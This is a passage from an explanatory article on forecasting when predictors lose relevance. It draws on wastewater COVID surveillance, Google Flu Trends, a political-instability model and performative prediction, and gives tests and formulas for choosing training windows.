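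The Danish and Dutch ratios show no such decline, but the regressions by Mustapha and colleagues do. Their best model predicts the logarithm of admissions from the logarithm of the previous week's wastewater level and the number of days since the start of 2022. Its coefficients imply that admissions at a constant wastewater level fell by about 31% a year in Denmark and the United States and about 20% a year in the Netherlands.

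The two results are compatible because admissions were not proportional to wastewater. In the Danish model, halving the wastewater level lowers admissions by only about 35%, so the ratio of admissions to wastewater rises as the virus becomes rarer. Denmark's median wastewater level was about 15 times lower under JN.1 than under BA.1. According to the model, that difference alone would raise the ratio by a factor of about 2.7 and hide the downward trend. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show whether the underlying relation has changed.

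Adding the day count to the US model, which let the relation drift with time, reduced the average percentage error from 27.4% to 11.2%. Mustapha and colleagues attribute the drift mainly to immunity from vaccination and infection, but also mention better early treatment and milder variants. Their data cannot separate these causes. Pfizer, which sells a COVID-19 vaccine and a treatment, employs some of the researchers. The measurements also changed, as Denmark cut its sampling sites from 202 in April 2022 to 29 two years later.

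The longest record, from Montpellier in southern France, covers 345 samples from July 2020 to November 2025 (Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2*). The rank correlation between virus levels in wastewater and recorded case incidence averaged about 0.75 within individual waves but was only 0.41 over the whole pandemic period. This would be expected if the two series rose and fell together in each wave but the number of cases per unit of virus differed between waves. A training window spanning several waves would then combine different relations between virus levels and cases.

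In the first Omicron wave, positive tests in Montpellier were high compared with the wastewater signal, possibly because people infected with Omicron shed less virus in their stool. Liabeuf and colleagues cite a modelling estimate of a 50–60% reduction. If shedding halves, the same amount of virus in the sewage means twice as many infected people. As immunity grows, however, fewer infected people need hospital care. The same variant can therefore make a wastewater model forecast too few cases and too many admissions.

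The timing of the wastewater signal was unstable too. The signal usually rose 2.5 to 30 days before the public health indicators, depending on the indicator and the wave, but in the first Omicron wave emergency consultations for suspected COVID-19 rose first. The lag that fits one wave best may therefore be wrong in the next, even if the predictor is still informative. *Wastewater Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Rural Kentucky, 2021–2023* also found that wastewater correlated more strongly with cases under Delta than under Omicron.

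### A German test of forecasts

High correlations do not guarantee better forecasts. Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany*, using data from June 2022 to the end of 2023. The relation between the wastewater signal and hospital admissions changed noticeably during this time. Admissions peaked in September 2022, but the wastewater signal peaked in December 2023. The researchers suggest possible reasons, including new variants, immunity, changes in laboratory methods and less complete reporting by hospitals.

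The models forecast the admission rate over 68 consecutive seven-day test windows. Most of them trained on the latest 70 days. The best model was ARIMA, a standard method that forecasts a series from its own past values and past forecast errors.

| Model | Error without wastewater | Error with wastewater | Error with wastewater alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.76% | 5.42% | not tested |
| Random forest | 8.54% | 6.62% | 6.66% |
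| XGBoost | 8.68% | 7.33% | 7.23% |

XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees, but it grows them one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Adding wastewater data made the best model slightly worse and the two tree-based models somewhat better, but the confidence intervals overlap in all three comparisons.

Drift is only one possible reason wastewater did not help ARIMA. Radermacher and colleagues point out that the two series contain much the same information. Wastewater would then be relevant but redundant, and it would add little even if its coefficient never changed. The target, a seven-day moving average, also favoured ARIMA, because the value for the first forecast day shared six of its seven days with data the model already had.

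The test also assumed that admissions data were complete and up to date. If admissions were reported late, past admissions would be less informative and wastewater data might improve the predictions more. The models that used wastewater data alone did about as well as the tree-based models that used both series, which suggests that wastewater data could replace admissions data when those are delayed.

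### Changes in testing and reporting

A predictor can also fail because officials, doctors or patients have changed how they produce the data. The number of recorded cases may then change even if the number of infections doesn't.

Home testing makes recorded cases a worse predictor of hospital admissions, because most people do not report the results. Each recorded case then stands for more infections, so a model with the old coefficient forecasts too few admissions. *Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations* reports that case counts in New York State correlated well with new hospital admissions in 2020 but predicted them less well during surges and after home testing expanded in August 2021.

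A model that forecasts recorded cases from wastewater will err the other way and predict too many. In *Use of Wastewater Metrics to Track COVID-19 in the US*, Varkila, Montez-Rath and colleagues (2023) followed 268 counties from January to September 2022. Wastewater accurately reflected high rates of recorded disease early in the year, but the association declined as home testing and vaccination increased. A forecaster who looked only at the correlation might have dropped wastewater just as case counts were becoming less trustworthy. Varkila and colleagues suggest that wastewater may be the better measure of how much virus is circulating.

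Changes in official rules alter data more suddenly. Japan switched to limited case notification in September 2022, near the end of the Tokyo test period. In France, many people had needed a negative test for the health pass that gave access to public places. When the pass ended, Liabeuf and colleagues write, mainly people with symptoms took tests, so there were fewer tests but a larger share of them were positive. A model that used the number of positive tests would therefore have gone wrong in a different way from one that used the positive share. The series ended on 30 June 2023, when the national system that collected the results shut down.

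When the rules change, an obvious response is to discard the older data. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in epidemics pertaining to notifiable infectious diseases in China*, tried this with influenza in Ziyang County. China had revised its influenza surveillance in 2017, and guidelines from 2020 let doctors confirm more cases with rapid tests. The researchers therefore trained one model on monthly cases from 2013 to 2021 and another on cases from 2018 to 2021 only, and compared their forecasts for 2022 and 2023. Both were seasonal ARIMA models, which forecast from past case counts and their yearly cycle, without other predictors.

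The shorter history hardly improved the forecasts. The mean absolute error fell from 130 to 127 cases a month, and both models did worse than a constant forecast equal to the test-period average. Discarding the older data removed the 2017 change from the training data, but another change followed. COVID-19 restrictions were in place in 2020 and 2021, and influenza rebounded sharply once China lifted them. Neither training set contained a comparable rebound.

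The models did differ in their estimates of uncertainty. The 95% prediction intervals of the model with the longer history contained the actual count in only 63% of the months, compared with 92% for the other model. But the other model's intervals were also much wider, averaging 882 cases instead of 196. They reflected the uncertainty more accurately, though intervals that wide would be of little help in planning.

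### Political instability

Political forecasters have met the same problem over decades instead of months. The best-known case is the model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010). It predicted the onset of civil wars, genocides and violent or abrupt losses of democratic government from four predictors: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries and state-led discrimination. Regime type mattered most. Partial democracies with factionalism, where rival groups compete for power and treat politics as a fight for their own side, had by far the highest risk.

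The model was over 80% accurate at distinguishing, two years ahead, countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable. It also passed a test on data from 1995 to 2004 that were not used to estimate it.

*The Future Is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2020) re-tested the model over successive periods and found that its predictive power varied greatly. It peaked in the decade that the original study had used for validation and was relatively poor in the years that followed. Testing a model on unseen data is good practice, but a single test period measures performance only under that period's conditions.

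The uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010 are an obvious possible cause of the decline, because they broke out in autocracies rather than factional partial democracies. Bowlsby and colleagues found that the uprisings do not account for all of it. They also found similar problems in two other models, one of nonviolent uprisings and one of armed conflict. They conclude that the drivers of instability change over time, and that a model's success in one period is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

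This reading is plausible, but the evidence for any one predictor is thin because only a few countries a year become unstable in this sense, perhaps a few dozen in a decade. With so few cases, accuracy will vary between periods by chance even if nothing has changed, and it is hard to tell which of four coefficients has shifted. Political forecasters may wait years to learn that a relation no longer holds, because they lack the weekly data that epidemic forecasters get.

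### When people respond to a policy or a forecast

In the cases so far, the forecaster is an outside observer. But policies and forecasts can change the relation a forecast depends on.

The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the coefficients of an economic model can change when policy changes. Economists now call this argument the Lucas critique. The coefficients summarise how people behaved under the policies of the time, but people take policy into account when they make decisions, so a new policy can change their behaviour. A model estimated under the old policy may therefore forecast well while that policy lasts but be a poor guide to the effects of a new one.

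The phone data fit this description. Suppose a government estimated the effect of movement on transmission during a lockdown and used it to predict how transmission would change if movement rose by 20 percentage points after reopening. The government would be assuming that trips after the lockdown are as risky as trips during it. But reopening came with masks and distancing, and in most of the countries that Nouvellet and colleagues studied, transmission rose less than the old relation between movement and transmission implied.

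Forecasts can similarly influence the outcomes they predict, a problem Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named in *Performative Prediction*. In their framework, the distribution of the data depends on the model in use. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that arise when people respond to it, so retraining would leave it unchanged.

Suppose that a region would have 1,000 cases next week if nobody reacted to the public forecast, and that for each case forecast, people take enough care to prevent half a case. If the office forecasts 1,000 cases, there will be 500. If it then forecasts 500 for the following week under the same conditions, there will be 750. If it keeps using the latest count as its next forecast, the counts will be 625, then about 688, and will eventually settle at about 667, where forecast and outcome agree.

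If the response is stronger, retraining makes the forecasts worse. Suppose each forecast case prevents 1.2 cases. A forecast of 500 then leads to 400 cases. Retraining lowers the forecast to 400, which leads to 520 cases, and the next forecast of 520 leads to 376, so the error grows each time. There is still a stable forecast, at about 455, but repeated retraining moves away from it. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining converges if the data change little enough when the model changes. The threshold for convergence depends on the shape of the loss function. With squared error and a single number to predict, as here, it is one case prevented per forecast case.

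An office with a rolling window could mistake these swings for drift with an outside cause and drop a predictor that measures the underlying threat correctly. It is hard to know how often this happens in real epidemics, because no one observes how many cases there would have been without the forecast. However, Gatalo and colleagues cite a robust literature suggesting that people keep more distance when case numbers rise.

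### Which changes a forecaster can know about

The causes differ in their speed, in whether they reverse, and in what a forecaster can learn about them before the target data arrive.

| What changes | Usual speed | Can it reverse? | What is known from outside the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per trip | Weeks to months | Yes | The dates of mask and distancing rules, but not how well people follow them |
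| Dominant variant | Weeks | An old variant seldom returns | The variant's share of infections, from genetic sequencing |
| Population immunity | Months to years, faster in a large wave | Yes, as protection wanes | Vaccinations, but only some infections |
| Testing rules and case definitions | A single day | By a new decision | Usually the exact date |
| Use of home tests | Months | Yes | When tests became available, but few of the results |
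| Causes of political instability | Years | Possibly | Little until long afterwards |
| Response to a forecast | Days to weeks | Yes | When the forecast came out, but not how people will respond |
| Search and writing habits | Days to months | Yes | Usually nothing |

A new testing rule is the easiest change to prepare for because the authorities announce it. The health office can mark the date, treat the data before and after it separately, or ask laboratories to report under both rules for a few weeks. Bloggers give no notice when they stop writing "spread", so the office has to detect that change from the series or from its forecast errors.

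Temporary changes call for a different response from permanent ones. The link between movement and infection returned in parts of the United States in the winter of 2020–21, so a forecaster who had removed phone data on movement from the candidate predictors the previous summer would have missed its return. When a case definition changes permanently, earlier counts are no longer comparable with later ones unless someone can convert them to the new definition.

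Forecasters can know when a change happens before they know how large it is. Sequencing showed Omicron replacing Delta while the switch was under way, but forecasters could learn the new number of hospital admissions per unit of virus in wastewater only as patients arrived. If a testing rule takes effect on Monday, the office in the running example knows at once that its old coefficient may no longer hold, but it still has to forecast for weeks before it can use counts made under the new rule to correct that coefficient.

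## Telling lost relevance from selection by chance

The predictors described so far worked for a time and then stopped. A predictor can also fail in the test period because it was never related to the target and passed selection by luck. If predictors keep losing their relevance, the forecaster needs to drop old data sooner. But doing that makes the problem worse if the forecaster keeps choosing irrelevant predictors, because avoiding them takes more data.

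### How good an irrelevant predictor can look

Suppose the health office extends its list from 40 search terms to 68, none of them related to influenza, and the weekly values are independent and roughly normally distributed. Over twelve weeks, the correlation between any one term and the case counts is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√11, or 0.30. It falls outside ±0.71 about 1% of the time. The probability that all 68 correlations stay within that range is 0.99⁶⁸, or about one half. The largest correlation on the list is therefore typically about 0.7, and the term with that correlation seems to explain half the variance of the case counts.

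The table shows how this depends on the window. The third column gives the number of irrelevant terms that would pass the office's rule, which keeps any term with a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. The last column repeats the earlier example, in which "fever" stops predicting cases and the same rule eventually drops it.

| Window | Typical largest correlation among 68 irrelevant terms | Irrelevant terms that pass, on average | New weeks before "fever" is out |
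|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 0.92 | 21 | 4 |
| 12 weeks | 0.71 | 7 | 8 |
| 26 weeks | 0.50 | 0.6 | 16 |
| 52 weeks | 0.35 | 0.01 | 31 |

Shortening the window from 52 weeks to 12 removes "fever" 23 weeks sooner once it has become worthless, but lets in about seven terms that were worthless from the start. Halving the list of candidates from 68 terms to 34 helps only a little, lowering the typical largest correlation over 12 weeks from 0.71 to 0.66.

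Chance correlations tend to be larger in real series, because each week's value resembles the last, which is called *autocorrelation*. If searches and cases each have a correlation of 0.8 with their own values a week earlier, then by a standard approximation 52 weeks are worth only 52 × (1 − 0.8²)/(1 + 0.8²), or about 11, independent weeks. The typical largest correlation is then about 0.7 again, even with a full year of data.

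Trends are even worse, because any two series that rise steadily have a correlation near 1, whatever they measure. A random walk is a series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. The correlation between two independent random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49 however long they run, as much as with five independent observations. A longer window therefore does not help, but correlating week-to-week changes instead of levels does.

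### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known failure of automatically selected predictors, and researchers have disagreed about why it failed. Google launched the service in November 2008 to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published this share after a delay of one to two weeks, while Google could estimate it within about a day.

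In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009), Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues chose the model's predictors from the 50 million most common US search queries. They fitted a model with each query alone, in each of nine regions, on three quarters of 128 weeks of data, then correlated its estimates with the CDC figures for the remaining quarter. Rotating the held-out quarter gave 36 correlations per query, which they averaged into a score. They then added up the top-scoring queries, and the sum of the top 45 fitted the held-out data best. This sum had a mean correlation with the CDC figures of 0.90 in the training years and 0.97 over 42 later weeks not used to build the model.

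All 45 queries concerned influenza or related illnesses, but 19 of the next 55 on the list did not. Some of these were about high school basketball, whose season coincides with influenza season. The fit dropped steeply after the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

If the 128 weeks had been independent, the largest correlation among 50 million irrelevant queries would typically have been about 0.47, so chance alone could not have produced correlations this high. But the weeks came from only four winters, and any query that rises every winter will fit them well. Basketball searches carry information about the date, which in turn helps predict influenza. Such a query is relevant by the definition given earlier, but it is redundant in any model that already includes the date.

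In spring 2009 a new influenza strain, H1N1 or "swine flu", spread outside the usual flu season. Google Flu Trends registered only about 3% of the excess illness that the CDC's network recorded nationally in that wave, according to *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013).

*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), written mostly by Google employees, examined which searches had stopped matching the CDC figures. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked them, but searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell well below them. Searches like these last two, about complications, antibiotics, cold remedies and related diseases such as strep throat, made up 88% of the model's search volume, while searches for flu symptoms made up only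 8%.

Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 queries, only 11 of which came from the old list. In the spring wave, the new model had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC figures, compared with 0.29 for the old one. But Google had trained the new model on data that included that wave, so the 0.95 is weak evidence of how well it could forecast. The new model also tracked the national figures closely that autumn, when it was running live, which is better evidence.

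Google Flu Trends then began to overestimate influenza-like illness. Its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, according to *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022). In the 2012–13 season, its estimates peaked at 10.6% of doctor visits, while the CDC's peaked at 6.1%. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

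The two failures probably had different causes. The 2009 failure most likely occurred because the selection had picked searches that go with winter illness in general rather than with flu specifically. That difference could not show up in four ordinary winters of training data, or in the 42 test weeks, which covered a fifth winter. Search behaviour may also have changed. Cook and colleagues suggest that people use different search terms when they fall ill in summer. They add that the CDC figures may have risen partly because worried people saw a doctor about milder symptoms.

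In 2012–13 the estimates rose and fell with the CDC figures but were much too high. Olson and colleagues suspect that media coverage changed how people searched, and Ginsberg and colleagues had warned at the outset that worry among healthy people could inflate the estimates. But a media panic lasting weeks doesn't easily explain overestimates that lasted two years.

Google had also changed its search engine. It reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Either change could permanently raise the number of flu searches per sick person, and the timing roughly fits. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because Google never published the full list of queries.

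### A rival that used one number

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Flu Trends with a simple forecast that this week's share of flu-related visits would equal the latest share published by the CDC. From March 2007 to August 2015, the simple forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Flu Trends. Google revised its model three times in those years, but its error after the first revision was still 0.38. The comparison assumes that the CDC publishes each week's figure by Friday of the following week. A longer delay would have increased the simple forecast's error.

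Losing to a forecast that repeats the latest figure shows that Flu Trends' forecasts were poor, but not whether its queries were badly chosen or had stopped working. The latest figure does well in both situations. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, explains why. If the average level of illness jumps, a model with the old average built into it makes the same error week after week. A forecast equal to the latest figure makes that error once and then starts from the new level. However, it is noisier, because last week's random variation enters this week's forecast, and it always lags when an epidemic is growing fast.

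Castle also argues that critics of large models confuse overfitting with failure caused by change. She says a strict significance threshold can control overfitting. With 10,000 irrelevant candidates and a threshold of 0.0001, only one passes on average. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, object that she offers no evidence that such a threshold works in practice, and that Flu Trends failed even after Google had cut 50 million queries to 45.

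The objection doesn't refute her point, since a strict threshold is meant to protect against chance, not against later change. But in a short window, a strict threshold can also reject good predictors. With twelve independent weeks, a term needs a correlation of 0.89 to pass at the 0.0001 level. In the earlier example, "fever" had a correlation of 0.89 while it was a good predictor, so the office would have rejected it about half the time.

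### Placebos, holdouts and refitting

A placebo test shows how good a fit chance alone could have produced. The office generates series that cannot be relevant, runs its whole selection procedure on them and records how well the selected series fit. If the real predictors it selected fit no better, chance can explain their later failure without drift.

The placebos must resemble the real series. Shuffling the weekly values of a search term destroys its autocorrelation, which makes the placebo too easy to outperform. Shuffling the week-to-week changes and adding them up again gives a random walk with steps of the right size, which is a harder test. The placebos must also go through every step of the selection. The Tokyo researchers used random series of this kind, but only to check the seven predictors that remained after they had searched through thousands of lagged series. The seven random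 series had not been chosen by such a search, so they were a weak test of the predictors.

A second test compares a predictor's performance on two holdouts. In their reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues distinguish *out-of-sample* testing, where the test data are a random part of the same population as the training data, from *out-of-population* testing, where the test data come from a different population, such as a later period. A predictor selected by chance should predict poorly on both, while one that has lost its relevance should predict well on held-out weeks from the training period but poorly on later weeks.

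The first holdout works only if the forecaster keeps it out of the selection. Ginsberg and colleagues chose among 50 million queries partly by scoring them all on held-out weeks, so those weeks could no longer be used to detect queries that had been selected by chance. Only the 42 later weeks were a real test. Autocorrelation causes a similar problem. A held-out week between two training weeks is nearly a copy of them, so it is safer to hold out whole blocks of weeks.

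The third test is to refit the same predictors on data from the test period. This comes too late to improve the forecasts, but it helps explain why they failed. If the predictors fit well with new coefficients, they are still relevant. To avoid mistaking a fit to noise for relevance, the office can refit on one part of the test period and measure the error on another.

Two studies in effect did this for Flu Trends, using its published estimate as the predictor. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Preis and Moat (2014) re-estimated the relation between the Flu Trends estimate and the CDC figures every week from January 2010 to September 2013, on windows of 4 to 32 weeks. Adding the estimate to a model based on past CDC figures lowered the mean absolute error by 16.0% with the 32-week window and by 52.7% with the four-week window. The four-week reduction is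 so large partly because the model without the estimate did badly on so little data.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected each new Flu Trends estimate with a random forest that used the previous three weeks of estimates and CDC figures. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. Some of the improvement must come from the CDC figures, which the original model did not use. But adding the corrected estimates to CDC data also improved forecasts one to four weeks ahead, in every season and in all but two regions. The searches were therefore still informative in the years when Flu Trends was failing. The main change was in the number of searches per case, and Google had kept the old coefficient.

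The table shows what each explanation predicts for the tests.

| Why the predictor failed | Held-out weeks from the training period | Later weeks | Later weeks after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance selection | Fails | Fails from the start | Fails |
| It stood in for the season | Passes | Passes until the disease comes out of season | Fails out of season |
| Its coefficient changed | Passes | Fails after the change | Passes |
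| It lost its relevance | Passes | Fails after the change | Fails |

### Rolling-origin evaluation

A single later test period can mislead, as it did for the political-instability model whose accuracy peaked in its original test period. Rolling-origin evaluation replaces it with many small ones. The *origin* is the date on which the office makes a forecast. With a twelve-week window, a two-week reporting delay and a one-week horizon, the procedure is as follows:

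1. Set the origin at the end of week 30 and take only the data that the office had then, which are searches up to week 30 and cases up to week 28.
2. Select the predictors on weeks 17 to 28 and estimate their coefficients.
3. Forecast week 31 and store the forecast.
4. Move the origin to week 31 and repeat the selection and estimation on weeks 18 to 29 to forecast week 32. Continue to the end of the data.
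5. Compare the stored forecasts with the actual counts, and plot the errors by date as well as averaging them.

Forecasters often spoil the evaluation by selecting the predictors once, on all the data, and then re-estimating only the coefficients at each forecast origin. Suppose the office picks the best of 68 irrelevant terms over 24 weeks and then "tests" it on the last twelve of those weeks. The term's correlation over the 24 weeks is typically about 0.51. It will tend to look good in the last twelve because the office used those weeks to choose it.

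The plot by date shows whether a predictor failed from the first test week or only after some later date.

### Tests for forecast breakdown

The economists Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi developed formal tests for the size and timing of such failures. Their forecast-breakdown test uses the *surprise loss*, a forecast's squared error minus the average squared error inside the window used to estimate the model. In the "fever" example, the error was 0.25 inside the window and 1.25 just after the change, so the surprise loss was 1.00. The test divides the average surprise loss over all forecasts by its standard error. A large positive result means that the model has forecast worse than its fit inside the window suggested.

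A positive result can occur without drift. With three coefficients, twelve weeks of data and a noise variance of 400, least squares has an average squared error of about 300 inside the window and at least 500 on new data, even if nothing has changed. The forecaster can correct for the number of coefficients, but that correction does not account for choosing the three predictors from 68 candidates, which lowers the error inside the window further.

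Their fluctuation test is better suited to separating chance from lost relevance. It compares the model's forecasts with a rival forecast, such as the latest count. For each test week, the office subtracts one forecast's squared error from the other's. It averages these differences over a stretch of weeks and divides the average by its standard error, then moves the stretch forward a week and repeats the calculation.

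Because the office looks at many stretches, the largest result has to exceed a higher critical value than usual. If each stretch covers 30% of the test period, the critical value at the 5% level is about 3.0 instead of 1.96. A predictor that was once relevant should give the model a lead that later disappears, while one chosen by chance should never give it a lead. Long stretches make the change hard to date, and short ones contain too few forecasts to establish a real lead easily.

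Trying several window lengths also makes chance findings more likely. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014) note in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* that forecasters usually set the length arbitrarily or from past experience, although results are often sensitive to it. If an office tried ten lengths and the tests were independent, each at the 5% level, it would find at least one false success 40% of the time. The windows overlap, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%.

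Rossi and Inoue calculate the test statistic for every window length in a range, take the largest or the average, and compare it with a critical value that allows for the search. This also guards against the opposite mistake of missing a predictor that works because the forecaster tried only one, unlucky length.

### Data as first published

Even a rolling-origin evaluation can understate forecast error if it uses data that were revised after the forecast date. Agencies revise their figures as late reports arrive. Kandula and Shaman report that the CDC's influenza figures take at least two to three weeks to become final, and sometimes change months later. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated their comparison on the figures as first published, the error of the one-number forecast rose from 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points, and that of Flu Trends from 0.38 to 0.42. The one-number forecast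 was still more accurate, but by a smaller margin, because its only input was a figure that the CDC later corrected.

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) designed their evaluation in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* around this problem. They forecast COVID-19 case rates in 306 US hospital regions, 7 to 21 days ahead, from each day between 9 June and 31 December 2020. With one exception, each forecast used only values that were public on that day. They could do this because the database described in *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* can return the data as they stood on a given date.

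Their basic model predicted case rates from the current rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. Five other models each added one indicator at the same three dates. Three indicators came from insurance claims for doctor visits, one from a survey that asked people whether they knew anyone ill in their community, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste.

McDonald and colleagues refitted the models every day on the latest 21 days of data. The window was short, but pooling all the regions gave 306 × 21 = 6,426 observations for at most six predictors. The number of independent observations was much smaller, because neighbouring regions resemble each other and the case rates were seven-day averages. Even so, chance could affect the fit much less than it could with 21 days of data from a single region.

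All the models beat a forecast of no change on average, but the best reduced the error score by only about 20%, and by about 10% at the longest horizons. Part of that reduction came from past case rates alone. The indicators also made a real contribution, since the improvement over the basic model nearly vanished when McDonald and colleagues replaced each indicator with random draws from its own history.

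They then repeated the work with final data. The scores were up to 10% better, and the ranking of the models changed. Two of the claims indicators, both measuring visits for COVID-like symptoms, did about equally well on final data. On first-published data, the one with the heavier revisions did worse than the other and hardly improved on the basic model. Its useful values did not yet exist when the forecasts were due, so a forecaster who had tested it on final data would have seen it fail in live use and might have wrongly suspected drift or a lucky selection.

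The indicators helped mainly when cases were level or falling. When cases were rising, and forecasts mattered most, only the Google searches improved on the basic model on average. The searches were also the exception to the rule of using data as first published. Google did not release the series until September 2020, and then with a delay of at least a week. McDonald and colleagues used the final values with no delay, arguing that there was no reason for the series to be revised and that Google could have released it sooner. The searches' advantage when cases were rising may therefore be partly due to data that no forecaster had at the time.

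## How long the training window should be

A longer training window averages out more noise but includes more outdated data. In simple cases, a forecaster who knew exactly how the data had changed could calculate the best length. Real forecasters don't know this, but these cases show what the best length depends on.

### After a single jump

Suppose the office forecasts next week's cases with the average of the last w values. The mean jumped by D exactly m periods ago, and the values vary independently around it with variance s². If w is at least m, the window holds m new values and w − m old ones. The average then has a variance of s²/w, and its bias is D times the old share of the window, (w − m)/w. As an estimate of the current mean, it has an expected squared error of

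s²/w + D²((w − m)/w)²

The forecast error is larger by s², the noise in the next value.

To find the minimum, write u for 1/w. The error becomes s²u + D²(1 − mu)², a parabola in u, and its slope is zero where 1 − mu = s²/(2mD²). The left side is the old share of the window, so the best share of old data is s²/(2mD²). Solving for the length gives

w* = m / (1 − s²/(2mD²))

If 2mD² is at most s², the error keeps falling as the window gets longer, so the office should use all its history. The table uses s = 1 and m = 4 and leaves out the noise in the next value.

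| Jump D | Best window | Error with the best window | Error with the 4 new values only | Error with the last 12 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | All history | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Including some old data often helps. After a jump of half a standard deviation, half of the best window predates the jump. Each old value lowers the variance, and a few of them add only a small bias, which is even smaller when squared. After a large jump, the benefit is negligible.

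A training window that is too long can do more harm than one that is too short, because the error it adds grows with the square of the jump, while a window that is too short adds at most the variance of a short average.

In the earlier example, weekly counts had a variance of 400 and their mean had risen six weeks before. The formula gives a best window of 6.2 weeks if the mean rose by 30 cases and 9 weeks if it rose by 10. For the smaller rise, the total squared error is 456 with a nine-week window and 458 with a twelve-week window. The error changes slowly near its minimum, so a rough guess is often good enough.

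The best length also changes as new data arrive. With s = 1 and a jump of 0.5, the office should use all its history for the first two periods after the jump, then only the latest 9 periods in the third and 8 in the fourth. The window should then grow again, to 12 or 13 periods by ten periods after the jump and 22 by twenty. *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, a study of forecasting regressions with an application to US stock returns, also finds that the best window changes over time, depending on the size of the break and how long ago it occurred.

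### Under steady drift

Now suppose that the mean rises by g every period. The average of the last w values describes the mean of about w/2 periods ago, so its bias is about gw/2 and its squared error about

s²/w + g²w²/4

The slope, −s²/w² + g²w/2, is zero at w* = (2s²/g²)^(1/3). With s = 1 and g = 0.1, this is the cube root of 200, or about 5.8 periods. Because of the cube root, the best length is not very sensitive to the speed of the drift. If the mean drifts half as fast, the best window grows only to 9.3 periods.

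If a reporting delay makes the newest count three weeks older than the forecast week, the bias becomes g(w + 5)/2. The best window shrinks from 5.8 to 4.6 weeks, and the squared error rises from 0.26 to 0.45. Shortening the window only slightly reduces the error the delay adds.

A more general bound covers both jumps and drift. Let Δ(w) be the largest gap between the current mean and the mean in any of the last w periods. Whatever path the mean has taken, the expected squared error of the w-period average is at most

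s²/w + Δ(w)²

since the variance is s²/w and the bias cannot exceed the largest gap. After a jump, Δ(w) is zero up to w = m and D beyond that. Under steady drift it is about gw. The bound is cruder than the exact formulas because it treats every value as if it were as outdated as the worst one. For g = 0.1, it is smallest at fewer than 4 periods instead of 6.

The office doesn't know Δ(w), but it can look for signs of it. It can start with a short window and keep lengthening the window while the new average agrees with the average from every shorter window to within sampling error. If this rule makes the window too long, the resulting average is still close to the one the best window would have given.

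Such a rule is weak because short windows have large sampling error. Four periods after a jump of one standard deviation, the averages of the last 4 and the last 12 values differ by 0.67 standard deviations on average, with a standard error of 0.41. A rule that requires a difference of two standard errors would usually miss the jump and keep the twelve-period window, which has more than twice the error of the best one. Other adaptive windows shorten only when a change detector raises an alarm, and they have the same problem.

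### Regression with a break at an unknown date

Pesaran and Timmermann extend the calculation for a single jump to regression. If the noise variance and the spread of the predictors stay the same, the best share of old data is

q s² / (2mδ²)

Here δ is how much the break changes the forecast at the current predictor values, and q depends on how unusual those values are. On average, q roughly equals the number of coefficients.

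The best window therefore gets longer as the number of coefficients grows. Suppose a break 20 weeks ago changed the forecast by half the standard deviation of the noise. With one coefficient, the best window is 22 weeks, about a tenth of it from before the break. With five coefficients, it is 40 weeks, half of it from before the break. With ten or more, the office should use all its data.

The best share of old data also rises if the data became noisier at the break, because the old observations are then more precise than the new ones.

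For a single predictor, Pesaran and Timmermann also give the expected error for any window. In the "fever" example, the coefficient fell from 1 to 0. Four weeks after the change, errors in the estimated coefficient add 0.50 to the squared forecast error with a twelve-week window, but only 0.13 with a four-week window. If the coefficient had not changed, they would have added 0.03 with the twelve-week window and still 0.13 with the four-week window.

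Because these results assume predictors that are independent of the noise, they exclude past values of the target, such as last week's cases, which most forecasters would want to use. The formulas also need the date and size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore compare methods that need less information:

- *Post-break estimation* uses a statistical test to date the latest break and discards everything before it.
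- *Cross-validation* holds back the most recent observations, here the last 25 of 100. For each possible starting point, it forecasts those observations one at a time from the data between the starting point and the forecast. It then picks the starting point with the smallest average error.
- *Pooling* makes a forecast from every starting point that leaves at least a minimum number of observations, here ten, and averages them with equal weights.

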